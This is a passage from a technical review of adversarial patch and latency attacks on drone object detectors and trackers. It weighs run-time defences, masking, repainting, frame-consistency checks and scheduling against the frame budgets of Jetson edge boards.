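Removing NMS eliminates the quadratic step. Wang and colleagues rejected this option because they considered detectors without NMS far from real-time speed on edge devices. But in their own tests on an Orin NX, the running times of DETR and its faster successor RT-DETR, which do not use NMS, hardly changed as the number of objects in an image rose from 0 to 100.

In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) took newer measurements on a Jetson AGX Orin, using TensorRT and FP16. They tested YOLOv10-n and YOLO26-n, both nano models without NMS, and the larger RT-DETR-l. Under their weakest attack, which hardly changed the running times, 99% of frames took no more than about 6 ms with either nano model and 19 ms with RT-DETR-l. These times include a simple tracker but not image preparation. The claim that detectors without NMS are too slow is therefore out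 of date for this board.

The margin would be smaller on a light drone with an Orin NX or Orin Nano, which are less powerful than the AGX Orin. A Raspberry Pi 5 can't run even nano models at 30 FPS, with or without NMS.

The YOLO26 head that avoids NMS also loses little accuracy. It lowers average precision by less than one point, whereas Underload lowers clean mAP50 on COCO by 8 to 12 points. The two measures differ, but the gap is large enough that a detector without NMS looks like the better choice against slowdowns.

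The tracker still has to process every box the detector outputs. It compares each new box with every existing track, and phantom boxes that persist become new tracks. Gu, Gao and colleagues report that the earlier attack SlowTrack, used against the NMS-based detector YOLOX-S on an AGX Orin, raised the average number of tracks from 20.5 to 1,678 and the tracking time from 3.3 to 140 ms.

Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues used a similar attack on detectors without NMS, with one fixed perturbation per detector on street scenes from KITTI. Detection times stayed within 1% of normal, but tracking slowed. The table shows the time within which 99% of frames finished and, in brackets, the share of frames that missed a 33 ms deadline. ByteTrack and OC-SORT match boxes to predicted positions, while BoT-SORT can first correct for camera motion.

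| Detector and tracker | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 | ε = 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10-n, ByteTrack | 6 ms (0%) | 10 ms (0%) | 16 ms (0%) | 40 ms (62%) |
| YOLO26-n, ByteTrack | 6 ms (0%) | 7 ms (0%) | 19 ms (0%) | 19 ms (0%) |
| YOLO26-n, OC-SORT | 13 ms (0%) | 16 ms (0%) | 47 ms (69%) | 43 ms (72%) |
| YOLO26-n, BoT-SORT with motion correction | 40 ms (6%) | 42 ms (9%) | 61 ms (95%) | 68 ms (100%) |
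| RT-DETR-l, ByteTrack | 19 ms (0%) | 21 ms (0%) | 31 ms (0%) | 38 ms (26%) |

YOLO26-n with ByteTrack met every deadline even at ε = 32/255, where the change to the image is clearly visible. The tracker that corrects for camera motion matters more for drones, because their cameras move constantly. That correction alone takes about 12 to 21 ms, so some frames are late even when the attack has almost no effect.

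A slower board also leaves less time for the tracker. YOLOv8n needs 25 ms per frame on an Orin Nano in FP16. If a detector without NMS took as long and the tracker normally took 4 ms, 4.3 ms of the 33.3 ms available per frame would remain, and the drone would miss its deadline if tracking took slightly more than twice as long as usual. At ε = 8/255, the attack made ByteTrack take 1.25 to 2.5 times as long on average with the two nano models, depending on the detector and the test. An attack that is harmless on the AGX Orin could therefore cause missed frames on a smaller drone.

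Capping the number of boxes that enter the tracker limits the extra work. With YOLO26-n at ε = 8/255, a cap of ten boxes per frame reduced the overall slowdown from 17% to 10% and kept 95% of the clean detections. A cap of five reduced the slowdown to 3% but kept only 67% of the clean detections. Tracks can still accumulate over time because the cap only limits new boxes per frame, so the software should also delete unconfirmed tracks quickly. Filtering by class would help too, since many of the phantoms were chairs, umbrellas and dining tables, which a drone following vehicles can ignore. An attacker could respond by producing only phantom cars, but Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues haven't tested that attack.

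## Run-time defences within the frame budget

Capping the number of boxes keeps a detector on time, but it can't reveal a car that a patch has hidden. Adversarial training can help against the patch and adds no time in flight, but a developer may have bought the detector as a finished file or may not accept the loss of accuracy on clean images. The alternative is a defence that processes frames as they arrive, which uses part of the frame budget. Researchers have tested such defences mostly on street scenes and photographs of people, and Nguyen and colleagues list defences for small objects among the gaps in the field.

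### A patch class inside the detector

A detector can learn to detect patches as a separate class of object. In *Adversarial YOLO*, Ji, Feng and colleagues (2021) added a patch class to YOLOv2, an early one-stage detector much larger than compact detectors. They generated 200 patches against four versions of the model, pasted 160 of them onto people in training photographs, and labelled both the person and the patch. When someone wears a patch, the resulting model, Ad-YOLO, returns one box for the person and another for the patch, so the operator also gets a warning.

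The extra class adds one score to each candidate box. For a nano YOLO with 80 classes, that would add 8,400 numbers to about 700,000, so the added time should be too small to matter. Ji and colleagues call the added time negligible but don't give a figure in milliseconds, and they ran their experiments on V100 data-centre GPUs.

A patch made for the model under attack cut the AP for people from 88.1 to 33.9 with ordinary YOLOv2, but only from 86.9 to 80.3 with Ad-YOLO. Three versions of YOLOv2 trained on patched images without the extra patch class reached only 56 to 62. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of the patch class, because Ad-YOLO was trained on patches made for all four versions, while the others appear to have been trained on a smaller variety.

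The attack also seems weaker than it could have been. In another test, 40 patches made for the other models and unseen in training lowered Ad-YOLO's AP to 77.8. An attacker who knows Ad-YOLO should do at least as well as one with ready-made patches, so the AP of 80.3 overstates its robustness.

*Robust Object Detection Under Adversarial Patch Attacks in Vision-Based Navigation* (Gu, Yoon and Jafarnejadsani, 2025) adapts the idea for tracking from a drone. Its detector, Ad_YOLO+, adds a patch detection layer to YOLOv5x and was trained on COCO and on VisDrone images in which a patch covers 30% of each object's box. It detected the patched targets with an AP50 of 71.4, compared with 8.8 for an undefended YOLOv5s. Its AP50 for the patches themselves was 85.4.

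But YOLOv5x is the largest of the five standard sizes, so the comparison is between a large defended model and a small undefended one. Even YOLOv5m, two sizes down, has 20.9 million parameters. The flights took place in AirSim, a drone simulator, on a computer with an NVIDIA GPU. The extra layer may add little computation, but a drone with an Orin Nano almost certainly couldn't run the rest of the network at 30 FPS.

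### Finding and masking the patch

Other defences leave the detector unchanged and clean the image first. *Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) trains a U-Net, a network that labels every pixel, to mark those that belong to a patch. A second step treats the patch as a square and extends the mask to every square that fits the marked pixels closely enough. The software then blacks out the masked area and passes the image to the detector.

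A square with sides of s pixels fits closely enough if it differs from the U-Net's mask in at most γ·s² pixels. With s = 25 and γ = 0.2, that allows 125 errors for a 625-pixel square. If the U-Net misses 100 pixels of the patch and wrongly marks 15 others, the true square is still within the limit, so the final mask is certain to cover the whole patch. At the usual input size, however, a one-metre patch seen from 50 metres covers fewer than 64 pixels, which allows at most 12 errors. The smallest patch that Liu and colleagues allowed for was 25 pixels wide.

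They tested the defence with Faster R-CNN on COCO and on xView, a dataset of overhead images. On COCO, a 100 × 100 pixel patch lowered mAP50 from 49.0 to 14.4, and the defence raised it to 45.0 without any loss on clean images. They ran the experiments on a server with RTX 2080 Ti desktop graphics cards, so the results don't show how long the U-Net would take on a drone. Canady and colleagues' detectors took roughly four times as long on a Jetson TX2 as on a desktop computer. At that ratio, a defence that adds 4 ms on a desktop would add about 16 ms on the Jetson.

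Some masking methods need no training. In *PAD*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024) look for regions that have little to do with the rest of the scene and differ from it in image quality. *AntiStyler* describes earlier defences as often too slow for real-time use and proposes a faster method that masks pixels with a random-looking style.

PAD did poorly when Wang and colleagues, who developed ARMOR, tried it on aerial images of their street scene. In one example, it found only one of two patches. They suspect that construction sites and similar areas make a smooth patch look normal by comparison.

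### Repainting the vehicle

Even a perfect mask leaves part of the vehicle covered. To measure the effect on drone detection, Pathak, Shrestha and AlMahmoud (2024), in *Model Agnostic Defense against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Object Detection*, trained seven detectors with 7 to 21 million parameters, including YOLOv5s, to find vehicles in VisDrone images, then covered 20% of each vehicle's box. On average, an adversarial patch hid 84% of the previously detected vehicles, while a plain grey patch hid 53%. Replacing every adversarial patch with a uniform colour would therefore still leave about half of these vehicles hidden.

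Pathak and colleagues instead trained a network with 1.2 million parameters to repaint the covered part. They pasted photographs of textures onto vehicles in images and trained the network to minimize the squared difference between its output and the original image. They used no adversarial patches in training. The network also doesn't depend on a particular detector, so a developer can replace the detector without retraining the defence.

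The repainting lowered the share of hidden vehicles from 84% to 59%. A plain grey patch with no defence hid fewer, so the network seems to leave some of the harmful pattern behind. A masking network of the same design did worse than the repainting network. The test excluded vehicles smaller than 0.1% of the image, about 20 × 20 pixels at the 640 × 640 input size. The car in the earlier example would fall below that limit at 100 metres.

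Pathak and colleagues report that the defence added about 4% to the average processing time per image. They name no processor and give no milliseconds. On a detector that takes 25 ms, 4% would be 1 ms, but this seems too low for a nano model. A repainting network usually ends with layers at full resolution, and one such layer with 16 input and 16 output channels needs:

640 × 640 × 3 × 3 × 16 × 16 × 2 ≈ 1.9 billion operations

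That is about a third of what the entire YOLO26n model needs. The 4% may be a share of a longer process that includes loading and resizing images, or it may be an average dominated by slower detectors.

For a physical test, they photographed 1:50 scale toy cars from 1 to 6 feet away, equivalent to about 15 to 90 metres at full size. In their example image, YOLOv5s missed a car with a printed patch but detected it after the repainting. The test has the same limits as Kong and colleagues' scale models.

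A stronger image generator restores more detection confidence. *Enhancing Object Detection Robustness* (2024) reports that patches lowered average confidence by 22%. Segment and Complete restored 3%, simple inpainting 5%, and a latent diffusion model 27%, more than the patches had removed. The generator may have drawn objects that look more typical than the ones the camera recorded, so higher confidence doesn't mean the image is more accurate. Diffusion models also usually refine an image over many passes, which is hard to fit into a 33.3 ms frame budget.

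GuardAI, an EU-funded project on protecting AI in edge devices, is working on recovery from patches without any training. In its *Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques*, Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos (2026) describe SaliSAM, which guides the recovery with a saliency map showing how strongly each pixel influences the network's output. Such a method would most benefit an operator with few labelled images. However, many saliency methods need gradients, which a compiled file usually doesn't provide. The report presents early baselines and leaves validation in more realistic conditions to later versions, so it doesn't yet establish that SaliSAM fits a drone's frame budget.

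### Agreement between frames and sensors

A car rarely vanishes between two frames, so a sudden gap in the detections can be a sign of an attack. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (Mu, 2024) applies this idea to road vehicles. Its method, ADAV, compares the detector's output with that of an earlier frame. It computes gradients only when the two disagree, to find the pixels responsible. The comparison should take well under a millisecond, since a tracker already does something similar, but the gradient step should take longer. Mu describes the method as real-time, but that requirement is looser for a car's computer than for a small drone's.

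Comparing detections across frames works only if the detector found the car in an earlier frame. If the car already carries its patch when it comes into view, the detector may miss the car from the start, leaving no inconsistency between frames. A patch whose effect grows gradually as the drone approaches might also avoid an abrupt change in detections.

GuardAI also studies checks between different tasks and sensors. A segmentation network can mark the pixels that belong to vehicles, and the software can raise an alarm if no detected box covers them. If the two networks share a backbone, the check needs less computation, but one attack may fool both. Yin and colleagues published an attack in 2022 that evades checks of whether the objects in a scene fit together, so agreement alone doesn't prove that an image is clean.

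An infrared camera offers more independent evidence because the printed colours of a patch matter much less in thermal infrared than its temperature and material. Pikoulis and colleagues propose infrared as a fallback for the ordinary camera, though they also mention cross-modal patch attacks, which target both. Running a second detector on every infrared frame would roughly double the computing time. Two networks of 23 ms each take 46 ms, or about 22 FPS.

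### How often to run the defence

Suppose the detector takes 23 ms, as YOLOv5s did on a Jetson NX, and the defence adds 15 ms. Each defended frame then takes 38 ms, and throughput falls from about 43 to 26 FPS. The camera delivers a frame every 33.3 ms, so the software has to skip about one frame in eight. The table compares this with running the defence less often, assuming the check for suspicious frames takes no time.

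| Schedule | Average time (ms) | Average FPS | Slowest frame (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 23 | 43 | 23 |
| Every frame | 38 | 26 | 38 |
| Every fifth frame | 26 | 38 | 38 |
| On suspicion, 5% of frames | 23.8 | 42 | 38 |
| On suspicion, all frames | 38 | 26 | 38 |

Running the defence on every frame leaves no frame undefended, but it slows processing on every flight, even when there is no attack. At 15 metres per second, the drone flies 57 centimetres while processing a frame, compared with 35 without the defence.

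Running the defence on every fifth frame keeps the average processing time well within the budget. The defended frame finishes 4.7 ms late, and the software catches up on the next one. But a printed patch still works on the other four frames. A tracker can follow the car through four missed frames if the defence reliably finds it on the fifth. The repainting network left 59% of the vehicles hidden. With a defence that weak, the car would stay hidden through three checks in a row, or half a second of video, about 21% of the time (0.59³). This assumes independent checks, but misses tend to come in runs, so longer gaps are likely.

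Some trackers also need detections in several successive frames before they start a new track, so they might never start one for a car that the detector finds only every fifth frame. An attacker who can alter the video, or turn a printed board as in the multirotor experiments, can time the attack to fall between checks. Varying the interval between checks at random makes this harder but leaves just as many frames unprotected.

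Running the defence only when an attack is suspected gives the lowest average processing time, at least while false alarms are rare. If a detector misses 5% of cars and 20 are in view, it misses at least one in 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% of frames. An alarm for every missing car would raise the average time to 32.6 ms, almost the whole frame budget. Waiting until the same car is missed in three consecutive frames would reduce false alarms to about 0.25% of frames if misses were independent, but it would leave the detector undefended against a real patch for 100 ms.

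An attacker can exploit the alarm in two ways. A patch that hides the car without looking suspicious does not set off the alarm, so the defence never runs. A few conspicuous patterns on the ground could keep the defence running on every frame, even if they hide nothing. This is a latency attack that needs no phantom boxes. A developer therefore has to plan for the 38 ms frame, however rare it is on ordinary flights.

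*ARES* (2025) applies selective activation to road vehicles, using a slow defence with a mathematical guarantee. It also schedules the computer's other tasks around the switch between normal and defended operation. The paper reports up to 8.9 times the frame rate of its baseline. Such a gain depends on how rarely the slow mode runs, so an attacker who can trigger it repeatedly would remove much of the gain.

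### Tests with an informed attacker

A run-time defence adds parts that an attacker can target along with the detector. The next table shows what the attacker knew when making the patch in each test.

| Defence | Patch made for | Result with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Ad-YOLO | The defended detector | AP for people of 80.3, down from 86.9 |
| Segment and Complete | Detector and U-Net together | More robust than the other defences tested |
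| Ad_YOLO+ | Standard YOLOv5 models | AP50 of 71.4 |
| Repainting, Pathak and colleagues | The detector alone | 59% of vehicles hidden |
| PAD, SHIELD and randomized smoothing | The detector alone | Average confidence of 0.14 to 0.30 |

Liu and colleagues ran the most demanding test, using the straight-through estimator to attack Segment and Complete through the yes-or-no threshold that produces its U-Net's mask. They had also trained the U-Net against patches designed to escape it. But Gu and colleagues note that Segment and Complete finds almost none of the natural-looking patches that were missing from its training data.

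Papers differ in what they mean by "adaptive", and Gu and colleagues mainly use it for a patch that changes size and position to follow its target from frame to frame. They made their patches using standard YOLOv5 models, so the 71.4 result doesn't measure how well Ad_YOLO+ would do against a patch made for it. Pathak and colleagues also made their patches without the repainting network. They expect patterns unlike the training textures to get past it, and an attacker could search for such patterns by computing gradients through both networks.

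The last row comes from Wang and colleagues' street scene, where the detector's confidence in the cars was 0.83 without a defence. SHIELD uses JPEG compression to remove fine detail from the image, which helped against patches of random noise but not against smooth adversarial ones. Randomized smoothing combines the detector's outputs on many noisy copies of the frame. It can need thousands of copies, and a thousand would take 23 seconds at 23 ms each. All three defences failed even though the attack was not designed to get around them, so an adaptive attack, which would be, could only have made the results worse.

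### Spending the time on a larger model

A developer with 15 ms to spare could use that time for a larger, adversarially trained detector instead. In Rey and colleagues' FP16 measurements, moving from YOLOv8n to YOLOv8s added 1.4 ms on the Orin Nano and 3.7 ms on the Orin NX. The larger model would run on every frame with the same added delay, so an attacker would have no schedule to exploit and no alarm to trigger.

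The additional parameters alone would probably improve robustness only modestly. If the trend in Takahashi and colleagues' classifiers holds here, moving from nano to small would add about 4 points of accuracy under attack. The larger model's main benefit may be on clean images. YOLO26s scores 7.7 points higher than YOLO26n on COCO after ordinary training, which could offset a good part of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training.

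The training itself matters more. On the aerial street scene, ARMOR's average confidence against a patch made for it was about twice that of the best run-time defence. PBCAT also beat earlier defences in tests by Li and colleagues. Both comparisons come from the developers of the training methods, and neither allowed the competing defences and a larger model the same processing time on the same board. The larger model still looks like the better first choice for a developer who can retrain the detector.

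A separate cleaning network makes more sense when the detector can't be retrained, or when attacks are so rare that any loss of clean accuracy would do more harm than occasionally missing a car hidden by a patch. A patch class adds almost no processing time per frame, so a developer who is already training against patches can easily include one and use it to trigger a slower defence.
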